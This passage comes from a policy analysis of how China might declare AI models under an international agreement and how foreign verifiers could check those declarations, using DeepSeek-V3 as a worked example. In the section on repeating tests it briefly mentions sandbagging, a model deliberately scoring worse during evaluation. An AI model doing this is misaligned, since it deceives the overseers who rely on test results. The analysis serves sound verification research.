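An agreement would have to specify whether estimates of training compute count all of a model's parameters or only those active for each token. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the estimate based on active parameters. V3 would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP only if all its parameters were counted.

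The chip-hours provide a check on the estimate. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, for *pre-training*, the main stage in which V3 learned from the 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion operations a second for each chip, a believable speed for an H800. On 2,048 chips, pre-training would take about 54 days, which agrees with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months.

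If DeepSeek had declared only a tenth of the chip-hours, each chip would have had to do more than 3,400 trillion useful operations a second, well beyond what an H800 can sustain in training. But the check would miss a much smaller lie, such as declaring 20% too few hours, because efficiency varies between projects. DeepSeek also supplied all the figures itself, and a careful liar would make them agree. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because the weights are public, but they cannot count the tokens it was trained on.

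The total of 2.788 million hours also includes 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle longer documents and 5,000 for later training. At the same speed, these stages would raise the estimate to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs, which may have used a lot of computing time. A rule limiting a company's total compute would have to count them, though a rule on the size of a single run might not.

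In the base model field, a declaration would need to list any models the new model was trained to imitate, as well as any whose weights it was built on. DeepSeek did not build V3 on an earlier model's weights, but it trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of a model from its R1 series. According to Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek had built R1 on the basic version of V3, so each contributed to the other.

Developers can also fill in some fields easily without disclosing much. DeepSeek has said it used publicly available information and licensed datasets, yet Stanford CRFM scored it zero on disclosing how it acquired its data. A declaration form would need to specify the detail required, such as the number of tokens from each type of source.

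### How much to disclose

The easiest option is for China to declare only totals, such as the number of filed services. The CAC already publishes these. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024, so by October 2026 services had roughly quadrupled and applications had grown ninefold. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the industry from such data. Trivium China estimated that about 2,000 companies offered generative AI to the Chinese public, and that only around 650 of them had built tools for other businesses.

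Filing totals are of little use for checking a limit on AI development, because V3 and a shop's customer service bot can each add one to the count. They would be more useful if China broke them down by training compute. For example, a statement that Chinese developers had completed four training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be specific enough for another government to dispute.

A page on each important model, like the one for V3, would allow much more checking. A verifier could work through the figures, follow a model from version to version and compare the entry with research papers and trade records. DeepSeek had published most of its figures, but a more secretive company would be giving rivals an idea of its budget and methods. The lines on chips and sites would be the most sensitive for Beijing. They would show other governments how many American chips China had and where it kept them,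 which could help Washington tighten its export controls.

The most revealing option is to let foreign officials read the full files, including test questions, training data records and computing logs. Only then could a verifier see whether a model had scored 95% on hard questions or easy ones. But the lists of blocked keywords would show what China censors, and detailed results on cyberattacks or weapons could help someone carry out an attack. Companies would also worry about exposing trade secrets. Even for a domestic registry, Hadfield and colleagues would not make developers hand over their models and datasets. China might therefore let foreign officials read the files only on Chinese premises, as the IAEA examines sensitive reactor designs on the premises of the country concerned.

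An agreement could use all three, with China declaring totals for ordinary services and a page for each model above a threshold, and opening a full file only when a verifier had a specific question. Britain's pilot register was similar. Pi and colleagues report that departments published a short description of each tool and were to share the details on request, though Britain now publishes both.

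### Fixing a file's contents with a hash

If full files stay closed until a dispute arises, the other side could rewrite them before a verifier sees them. A *cryptographic hash* can guard against this. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a second file that produces the same string.

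Suppose that Chinese officials had compiled a full file on V3 in December 2024:

1. They add a long random number to the file and keep both secret.
2. They run the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters.
3. They give the string to the verifier, who learns nothing about V3 from it.
4. Two years later, the two sides disagree about how many chips DeepSeek used. China hands over the file and the random number.
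5. The verifier runs them through the same function. If the string matches, nobody has altered the file since December 2024.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the file contained only a number of chips, a verifier could hash every number up to a million in seconds and find the match. Officials could also hash each part of the file separately, with its own random number. They could then disclose the records on chips without revealing the blocked keywords.

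Hashes would make it harder for a state to revise its records after declaring them. In 1992, when inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's declaration, the obvious worry was that it would produce new records to fit the results. A state that had already given the verifier a hash of its records could not replace them without the verifier noticing.

A hash does not show that a file is true or that a list of models is complete, because a state can hash a false file or leave a model out. A hash cannot force a state to open a file either, so an agreement would need a penalty for refusing. The agreement should also allow only one hash for each version of a model. Otherwise a state could prepare several contradictory files and later open the one that suited it.

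Hashes could also identify versions. Anyone who downloads V3 can compute a hash of its weights and compare it with one in a declaration. A match would prove that the downloaded weights were identical to the declared ones. But even a trivial change to the weights would produce a different hash, so a mismatch would not show whether the developer had built a new model or made a tiny correction.

### When a declaration should be due

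A state could declare a model when training starts, when the training run passes a certain amount of compute, or when the developer releases the model. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 chips that together did about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the run would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP on its seventeenth day. A declaration at that point would have reached a verifier more than five weeks before pre-training ended, while one at release would have come after all training had ended.

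McKernon and colleagues chose registration before public release. They argue that a developer registering at the start of training couldn't yet report test results or final compute, and would have to register many models it never releases. They accept that a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it or testers lose control of it, and they want governments to gain more insight into development in the long run. Their choice suits a first national registry but not an agreement to limit training, because training is already finished by the time a model is ready for release.

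Declaring in stages would avoid much of this conflict. A developer would report the planned compute, chips and site before starting a run that it expected to exceed the threshold, and the actual figures when the run ended. It would then report test results before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. China already makes chemical companies report next year's plans and last year's output, so the principle would be familiar to its officials.

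The requirement to report before internal use matters because developers use models to build other models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to *Assembly of Experts*, but the V3 report from the previous month already describes learning from a model in the R1 series. That model may well have been unreleased. If declarations were due only at release, it could have gone undeclared while DeepSeek was using it to help train V3.

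The threshold is hard to set. McKernon and colleagues suggest registering any model that exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. DeepSeek's V3 had about a thirtieth of that compute, a seventh of the tokens and a twenty-seventh of the active parameters, yet it matched leading closed models in DeepSeek's tests. The proposal has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models with dangerous abilities in fields such as biology or cyberattack. V3 exceeded that, but DeepSeek would have had to register it only if somebody had shown it had such abilities or if DeepSeek had trained it mainly on data from those fields.

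A general threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered V3, but it would also have required more declarations from smaller developers. Any fixed threshold will also become outdated, because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. The threshold should count all the compute behind a model, including its base model's. Otherwise a company could divide one large run into several smaller ones and call each a new model. Under this rule, R1 would count as at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however little compute DeepSeek added to the base version of V3.

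Tracking compute alone would still miss some important changes, such as the jump in hacking ability between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A rule from McKernon and colleagues could catch these changes. A developer would submit a full new entry whenever a version exceeded the best earlier one in its family by 20% in size, compute, training data or a relevant dangerous ability. The developer would report only the new version's name for smaller changes. GLM-5.3 would have needed a full entry because of its exploitation score. McKernon and colleagues warned in 2024 that reliable tests of such abilities did not yet exist. That is less of an obstacle now, at least for cyberattack, because Z.ai and government institutes measure that ability.

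The same plan would have developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which is too slow on its own. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025, an improved V3 in March and a model for mathematical proofs in May. *Assembly of Experts* counts six models with V3's architecture by the middle of 2025. All have the same number of parameters, so a rule based on size would not have required a new entry for any of them. If DeepSeek had updated its declaration only in December and June, a verifier would not have seen R1 in it until five months after the model's release.

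China's existing deadline of ten working days for reporting changes would be a better model for new versions, if the rules specified clearly which changes counted. The twice-yearly confirmation would still be useful for catching entries that developers had forgotten. In 2022, for example, British police published an entry for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse and promised to add an impact assessment before using the tool. Pi and colleagues found that the entry still had no assessment in 2025, and that only other sources revealed that the police had put the project on hold.

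## How could a foreign or international verifier check the declaration?

Suppose China gives a verifier a declaration that lists its 1,245 filed AI services and has a separate page on each important model. The verifier can check whether the entries are correct by examining them, but needs evidence from outside the filings to check whether the list is complete. Nobody appears to have designed either kind of check for China's filings, so the methods below come from auditing, arms control and research on verifying AI agreements.

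### Documents, records and interviews

An auditor starts with the file behind an entry and looks for figures that should agree. Lychee Chat, the imaginary Guangzhou company, might declare that it trained its adapted model on 64 rented chips for 20 days. The firm that owns the chips should then have billed Lychee for about 30,700 chip-hours. A bill for 300,000 chip-hours would suggest a much larger project.

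For this to work, the host state has to open the files to auditors, let them choose which ones to read, and make companies keep records for several years. Even then, a company that lies about its training can write other documents to match. The chip owner's invoice is better evidence than Lychee's report because the owner keeps accounts for its own purposes. But a government could order both companies to give the same false figure.

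A verifier could also compare provincial records with central ones. Both the Guangdong office and the national CAC should have a copy of Lychee's model filing. Suppose the provincial copy shows that the model wrongly refused 5.7% of suitable questions, while the national copy gives 4.3%. Lychee may have improved the model between the two reviews, or someone may have changed the figure. The letters between the two offices should show which happened.

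This comparison requires access to two levels of government, and the verifier should name the entries it wants only at the last moment. The comparison would catch clerical errors and careless tampering, but not a lie that Lychee told at the start, because both offices would have copied it. It would also be of little use if Beijing told the provincial office to alter its records too, unless that office had already given the verifier a hash of the original file.

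A verifier can interview Lychee's engineers separately and ask which model they started from, how long they trained it and what they changed after officials tested it. The host state has to let the verifier choose whom to interview and speak to them without an official present. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that an interview exposes a violation only if the person knows about it and wants to disclose it. A government can keep the few people who know about a violation away from the verifier, or give the work only to people it trusts.

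Harack and colleagues think interviews could be more than enough when little is at stake. They doubt that states would accept thorough interviews about their most sensitive work, because an engineer who answers freely may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

### Repeating the declared tests

A verifier can check test results more directly by questioning the model again. If Lychee declares that 95% of its answers to 1,000 questions were acceptable, another 1,000 questions from the same bank should normally give a result between 93% and 97%, and 88% would be too low to explain by chance.

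The verifier needs the question bank and an account without the moderation layer, like the account Lychee gives Chinese officials. It also needs the version of the model that Lychee tested. If Lychee has updated the model since then, a different result does not show that the declaration was false. Open-weight models are much easier to check, because a verifier can download the weights, compare their hash with the declared one and run the tests on its own computers without China's help.

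Even a perfect match can mislead, because the company may have written easy questions or may send the verifier's account to a better-behaved version of the model. The verifier should therefore add its own questions. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep some of their test content secret so that developers cannot prepare for it. But the host state will want to know that a secret test measures what the verifier claims and does not collect intelligence about Chinese models. Their report suggests developing public tests that could check the hidden ones, but this is still a research idea. It also describes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse during a test, as an open problem.

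A verifier could check how much compute went into a model by rerunning part of its training, since testing the finished model does not show this. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The verifier would pick one interval at random, train from the copy at its start with the declared data and code, and check that the result closely matched the copy at its end. Rerunning a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 2,700 chip-hours, or a little over a day on 100 chips similar to those DeepSeek used.

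Few developers would hand over their code, data and saved models so that a verifier could rerun the declared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, therefore proposes doing the analysis on physically secured chips. It lists recognising code and data designed to fool the rerun as a serious unsolved problem. Even a successful rerun would confirm only the declared run, and the developer could have done a second one elsewhere.

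### How many entries to check

A verifier could not examine 1,245 services in this much detail, so it would choose some at random. Suppose that 5% of the entries, or 62, are false and the verifier checks 60. The chance that all 60 are true is:

(1,183 ÷ 1,245) × (1,182 ÷ 1,244) × … × (1,124 ÷ 1,186) ≈ 0.043

The verifier therefore has about a 96% chance of picking at least one false entry. If only one entry in the whole declaration is false, the chance falls to 4.8% (60 ÷ 1,245), and the verifier would have to check 1,183 entries to raise it to 95%.

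These figures assume that the verifier recognises every false entry it examines. The last column of the table shows what happens if it recognises only half of them.

| False entries among 1,245 | Chance that 60 checks include one | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 96% | 78% |
| 10 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Random checks can reveal widespread carelessness but are likely to miss a single deliberate lie, which matters more for an agreement on frontier models. A verifier would do better to check every entry for a model above the agreed compute threshold and sample the rest, where a false entry, such as one about a shop's customer service bot, would do little harm.

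None of these percentages applies to a model that China left out of the declaration. If a developer had trained a frontier model in secret, all 1,245 declared entries could still be true, and checking every one of them would not reveal the missing model.

### Satellite images and electricity

Showing that something does not exist is much harder than showing that it does. A verifier can narrow the problem by counting a limited resource that the forbidden activity needs, as Harack and colleagues describe. The more of a country's AI chips a verifier can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. The verifier must first locate the chips, and large data centres are visible from space.

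Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be for outsiders not to notice it, measuring size in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Cooling equipment is the most revealing feature. The training times in the table assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
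|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for such a small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, based on a single analysis in which an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate is for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a state is trying to hide it.

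Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a secret run of that size needs a large site or a very long time. They would be a poor way to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used more than that to train V3 on 2,048 chips. By the same measure, these chips would draw about 2 MW, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. A developer could also divide a larger run between several small sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that dividing a run will soon reduce efficiency only slightly.

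An image also cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing, so a site used to train a forbidden model can look the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses nearly as much power at night as during the day, which distinguishes it from an office block but not from an aluminium smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. A verifier would also need the records of China's state-owned grid companies, so Beijing would control the evidence.

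A power meter installed by the verifier would reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter outside the operator's control can pick up this rhythm for a whole data centre, and that hiding it is expensive. Other work with a regular cycle can set off a false alarm, so the signal would justify further questions but not prove a violation. China would have to let the verifier install the meters, which could monitor only the data centres the verifier already knew about.

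### Chips, published models and informants

Chip sales are a better guide to how much might be hidden. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips and their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many more, leaving around a million chips worldwide unaccounted for.

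Suppose a verifier found the owners of China's 1.12 million chips and accounted for 95% of the computing the chips did. The other 5% would equal the work of 56,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months if it all went to one secret project. The verifier would therefore need a very thorough accounting to rule out a single forbidden run.

Sales records show who bought a chip, but not where it is now or how it is being used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that exporters, auditors and the American government could start using methods to check a chip's location, user and use within about a year. They wrote mainly about American export controls, so their methods would not automatically cover chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. To count those chips, a verifier would need access to Chinese factories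 or their production records.

An easier method is to compare the declaration with what Chinese developers publish in app stores, in research papers and on sites that host open models. This lets a verifier find published models that were wrongly left out, without any help from China. It would not reveal a model that a company kept for its own use, but publications sometimes contain hints of one. For example, a verifier who read DeepSeek's V3 report when it came out could have asked about the R1-series model it mentioned.

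People inside a secret project could reveal it. Suppose 200 people know about an undeclared training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With only 20 people, it falls to 18%. In reality they would not decide independently, since a government that frightened one would probably frighten the others.

Harack and colleagues sketch a scheme to protect whistleblowers. Staff certain to know the relevant facts would regularly travel to a neutral building, where each could report a violation in private. Organisers would combine the answers before either government saw them. But a state could hide the project from those staff, choose loyal ones or threaten their families. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowing to work in fairly open settings such as academic research, but not in armies or secret government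 projects. China would also have to promise not to punish people for telling foreigners what it might regard as state secrets.

National intelligence agencies need no such promise. They can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computer systems, and may be the only ones able to find a well-hidden military project. But an agency may refuse to reveal its source, and other countries may then be unable to judge the evidence. The accused state can also object to the source, as North Korea did when the IAEA used American satellite images.

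### What the verification studies recommend

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. It sorts them into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for advanced hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods for verifying international AI agreements were not yet feasible, but argued that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often take their place. They wrote their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the report addresses three aims: locating AI chips, checking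 that known chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of models.

Baker and colleagues give declarations a more explicit role. They divide verification into checking the computing that a state declares and checking that there is none it has not declared. The second part includes unexplained work in known data centres as well as hidden ones. They propose six largely independent methods, so that a state which defeated one might still fail to defeat another:

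- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The table compares four of the studies.

| Study | Role of declarations | Available now or soon | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|---|
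| Scher and Thiergart | Reports on chips and computing, which inspectors can check | Inspections in person | Many of the ideal technical methods |
| Baker and colleagues | A statement of all large-scale computing, to test for truth and omissions | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, devices on networks and sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | The starting point for checks | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on what data centres compute |
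| Koopmanschap and Barten | Bringing existing chips under monitoring when an agreement starts | Tracking new chips and finding large sites | Finding small or concealed sites |

The studies disagree most about how far verification can rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that a fully developed programme of either could verify compliance on its own, although they admit that its effectiveness is uncertain. Harack and colleagues think such programmes could be politically useful, alone or alongside other methods, but consider them less suitable as the main support for an agreement. The more cautious view seems right for China, because foreigners could do little to protect a witness who lived there.

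They also differ in how long the technology will take. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet verify detailed rules on what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious work might make it possible. They preferred devices outside the chip, some of which engineers might design and install after only months of concentrated effort. New features inside chips would take years to spread, and a rival state could hardly confirm that the features had no hidden purpose. Baker and colleagues warned that states could probably get around both kinds of mechanism until researchers had solved many of the problems they listed.

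Some of that work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, as raw evidence of what they computed. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two trials. Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats declared computations on a rack of Nvidia chips, and another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment. A single rack is far smaller than a national network of data centres, and Amodo has a commercial interest in the field. Still, verifiers now have working equipment to test, and they had much less of it when RAND and Oxford published their reports.

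Chinese and Western researchers have also written about verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how to turn aims for AI governance into specific claims that each country could check. It describes methods that rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and says that these vary in maturity.

These studies mostly concern chips and computing, which China's filings hardly cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training and track chips to enforce the limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft agreement would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Satellites could not detect so few chips, so the plan depends on states declaring their existing chips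 honestly at the start, or on someone exposing any state that does not.

A list of models would still be useful in such a system. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that includes a digital fingerprint of each model. A verifier who found an unfamiliar model running in a data centre could use its fingerprint to look up whether anybody had declared and tested it.

### Can a state vouch for itself?

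A sceptic could object that this process only makes China's own claims look more credible. A company assesses its own model, the CAC accepts the assessment and the government sends it abroad. The assessment then becomes an official declaration under an international agreement, although nobody outside China has learned anything new.

If a verifier announced that it had checked 60 entries and found no errors, there is a risk that politicians would take this as proof that China had no secret models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification. Some Chinese experts make a similar demand, including Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*.

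But a formal declaration also gives other states something they can show to be false. Suppose China submits a declaration meant to list every data centre above 10 MW, and a satellite then photographs an unlisted 100 MW data centre in western China. The image shows that the declaration is incomplete, so the verifier can demand an explanation without first finding out what the chips are computing. Without a declaration, the same image would show only that China has a large data centre, which is legal. Harack and colleagues argue for basing agreements on declarations because a verifier then needs to find only a discrepancy.

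A verifier has more chances to find discrepancies if it can compare reports from several sources. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has called for international reporting by both AI developers and the companies that provide their computing. He said in the initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) that such a system would help to detect attempts to avoid domestic rules. If a cloud company reported that it had rented 20,000 chips to a developer for three months, and the developer declared no large training run, a verifier would know which companies to ask about the discrepancy.

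This reply works only if the declaration is precise. A verifier could use an image of a data centre to challenge a list of sites, but not a statement that China has 1,245 filed services. Rental records could contradict a figure for training compute. The other state must also be able to act on any contradiction it finds. The United States and China might be able to raise it through the dialogue and incident channel they agreed in September 2026, which Stan (2026) describes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but a right to inspect the site would be far more useful.

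Evidence that contradicts the declaration must also come from a source the declaring state does not control, so comparing files from different Chinese offices is not enough. Records from abroad would meet this condition. Chinese companies train many of their best models on chips in other countries, whose governments can obtain rental contracts, customs papers and electricity bills without asking Beijing. A false declaration about one of those training runs would therefore be risky for China.

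A military project inside China, with Chinese chips and a small, loyal staff, would leave far less evidence that foreigners could reach. If China left it out of the declaration, they might never know anything that contradicted the declaration. They may have the best chance of finding such a project because of its size. Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's, so a large training run would need more of them and probably more electricity, which would make the site harder to hide.

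## Would Beijing share its filings?

No Chinese law appears to prohibit the government from telling another state what companies have put in their AI filings. Several rules stop companies and individual officials from doing so without permission, so a declaration would need high-level approval. Whether China's leaders would give it depends more on politics than on law. So far they have agreed to talks and to warnings about incidents.

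### Confidentiality, data and state secrets

Officials who handle filings have a duty of confidentiality. Under Article 29 of the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, institutions and staff that take part in security assessments and inspections must protect the personal information and trade secrets they learn of, and may not leak them or "illegally" provide them to others. Article 19 of the 2023 Interim Measures repeats this duty for generative AI and adds state secrets.

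The word "illegally" implies that officials may pass information on when they have a legal basis. The duty also doesn't cover everything in a filing. A service's function is hardly a secret once the public can use it. A model's training compute could be a trade secret if the developer had kept it private, but DeepSeek published its figures for V3, so those are not. The agencies that wrote these two sets of rules could add an exception for international declarations, though Article 38 of the Data Security Law places a similar duty on every state body.

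Article 19 also lets officials require a provider, during an inspection, to explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. This could help with a declaration because the CAC could obtain some details that a filing leaves out, but only from companies that offer a service to the public.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers requests for data from foreign courts and law enforcement bodies. Chinese authorities handle these requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Organisations and individuals in China may not give such bodies data stored in China without official approval. If an American investigator asked Lychee Chat, the imaginary Guangzhou company, for its training logs, Lychee would need permission to send them. If it sent them without permission, it could be fined up to five million yuan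 in a serious case.

This restricts Lychee much more than it restricts the government, which gives the approval. A verifier under an AI agreement might not count as a law enforcement body, but the Chinese term (执法) can include administrative regulators, so a cautious company would ask for approval anyway.

Beijing recently objected when a foreign regulator investigated a Chinese company directly. On 19 August 2026, the Justice Ministry found that the European Union had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com under its rules on foreign subsidies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. China had not agreed to that investigation, so the case is a poor guide to how it would treat inspections under a treaty it had signed. But the case suggests that a verifier would have to obtain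 company records through the government, which would make them weaker evidence against the government's own declaration.

The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers matters such as defence, diplomacy and technology when disclosure could harm national security or interests. An ordinary chatbot's filing is unlikely to qualify, but officials can classify information they consider sensitive. A state body must follow separate procedures to give secrets to a foreign party. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. The questions that CAC officials put to a model before approving it would fit that description well.

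Military systems would be harder still to declare. The Data Security Law leaves the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so no civilian ministry could declare the military's models on its own authority.

### The export controls of October 2026

The newest proposed restrictions concern technology more than information. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November.

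Exporters would need a licence for the restricted technologies and could not export the prohibited ones. AI that generates and mutates malicious code would be prohibited, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

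Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The registration covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Each exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. According to an account affiliated with state media, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

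A declaration that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would transfer no technology, so these controls should not prevent it. They could matter if a verifier wanted to check the figure. The commerce ministry explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreign customers can still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. A verifier could presumably also test a model through an account without an export licence.

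Running a closed model on the verifier's own computers abroad, by contrast, could count as an export, because the ministry treats local deployment overseas as one if the model contains restricted technology. It offers automatic licences for lower-risk cases, such as a company's own cloud abroad, but a foreign inspector's computers are unlikely to qualify. Rerunning part of the training would raise the same problem, because the verifier would need the developer's code and saved models. Inspectors could avoid some of these difficulties by working in China.

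Models that are already open and technologies that researchers have published are exempt. The ministry also plans automatic licences for new open releases, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. An exchange of testing methods might qualify as joint research or standards work, unless the methods included a listed technology such as AI for finding vulnerabilities.

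The registration records could fill a gap in the CAC's lists. A company that licensed a model only to foreign customers would not need to file it with the CAC, but it might now have to tell the commerce ministry who was receiving the technology and why. Companies that sell access through a programming interface would still not appear in either system.

The rules could become stricter. According to the risk intelligence firm RANE, officials who met AI companies in July discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law. If that happened, engineers who spoke freely to a foreign verifier would have even more to fear, unless an agreement explicitly protected them.

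### What a treaty would change

Under China's 1990 law on making treaties, any treaty whose terms differ from existing Chinese law needs ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. A ratified AI treaty could give officials a legal basis to share information and admit inspectors. But China's constitution has no general rule on whether a treaty prevails over a conflicting law, so negotiators would be wise to also ask for changes to the domestic rules. A summit statement would not have the same legal force, but officials could still use their existing powers to approve a limited exchange of information.

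| Law | Position today | What a treaty could do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality rules for filings | Officials need a legal basis to share trade secrets or personal information | Provide that basis |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Companies need approval to answer foreign courts and law enforcement | Set terms for approval |
| State secrets law | State bodies need approval to share secrets | Oblige China to approve or declassify specified information |
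| Draft export controls | Leave room for facts about a model, but restrict or ban some transfers of technology | Require licences or exemptions for inspectors |

### What Beijing would want to leave out

The self-assessment in a model filing is more than 100 pages long, according to the law and policy publication Lawfare. A declaration would need only a small part of it.

Beijing probably has the most reason to withhold the blocked keywords and political test questions. The February 2024 predecessor of GB/T 45654-2025 recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Sharing such a list would reveal what China censors and help users get around the filters. A verifier could do without it, since checking compliance with an agreement on dangerous AI doesn't require knowing which names a chatbot refuses to discuss.

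Without the political questions, a verifier could not repeat the official test or confirm the overall score, because at least 400 of the 2,000 questions in a company's main test bank must concern violations of "socialist core values". The verifier could still use separate results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, if China started requiring those tests. Even then, China would want to declare only the scores and keep the dangerous answers private.

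Trade secrets are more difficult because some of them are what a verifier needs. China could protect them by declaring a range instead of an exact figure. For example, it might state that training DeepSeek-V3 took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. But DeepSeek could then have used almost three times as much compute without making the declaration false, and a verifier could no longer check the declared compute closely against chip-hours. Narrower ranges would help, as would giving the verifier a hash of the exact figure and disclosing the figure itself only in a dispute.

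China could easily omit companies' identity documents and personal contacts from the filings it shares. The names of the people responsible for security at each developer would interest foreign intelligence services, and a single government contact could pass on urgent questions instead, though more slowly.

Beijing would be most reluctant to declare chips and data centres, since the details could help Washington tighten its export controls. The US Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, further limiting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But if a declaration left out chips and data centres, a verifier would have little chance of finding an undeclared training run.

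Beijing could avoid this problem by giving the details to an international body instead of the American government. Chinese chemical companies already supply commercial information to the OPCW, which has rules on protecting it. Beijing would need to believe that a similar body for AI could keep secrets from its most powerful members.

### Who would send the declaration

No Chinese rule appears to make any body responsible for declaring AI systems to other states. Four bodies could take on the job, but each has only part of what it requires.

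| Body | Useful powers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Collects filings, tests models, inspects providers and orders corrections | Filings on models that companies or the military keep for internal use |
| Foreign ministry | Negotiates agreements and communicates formally with other governments | Technical records and control over developers |
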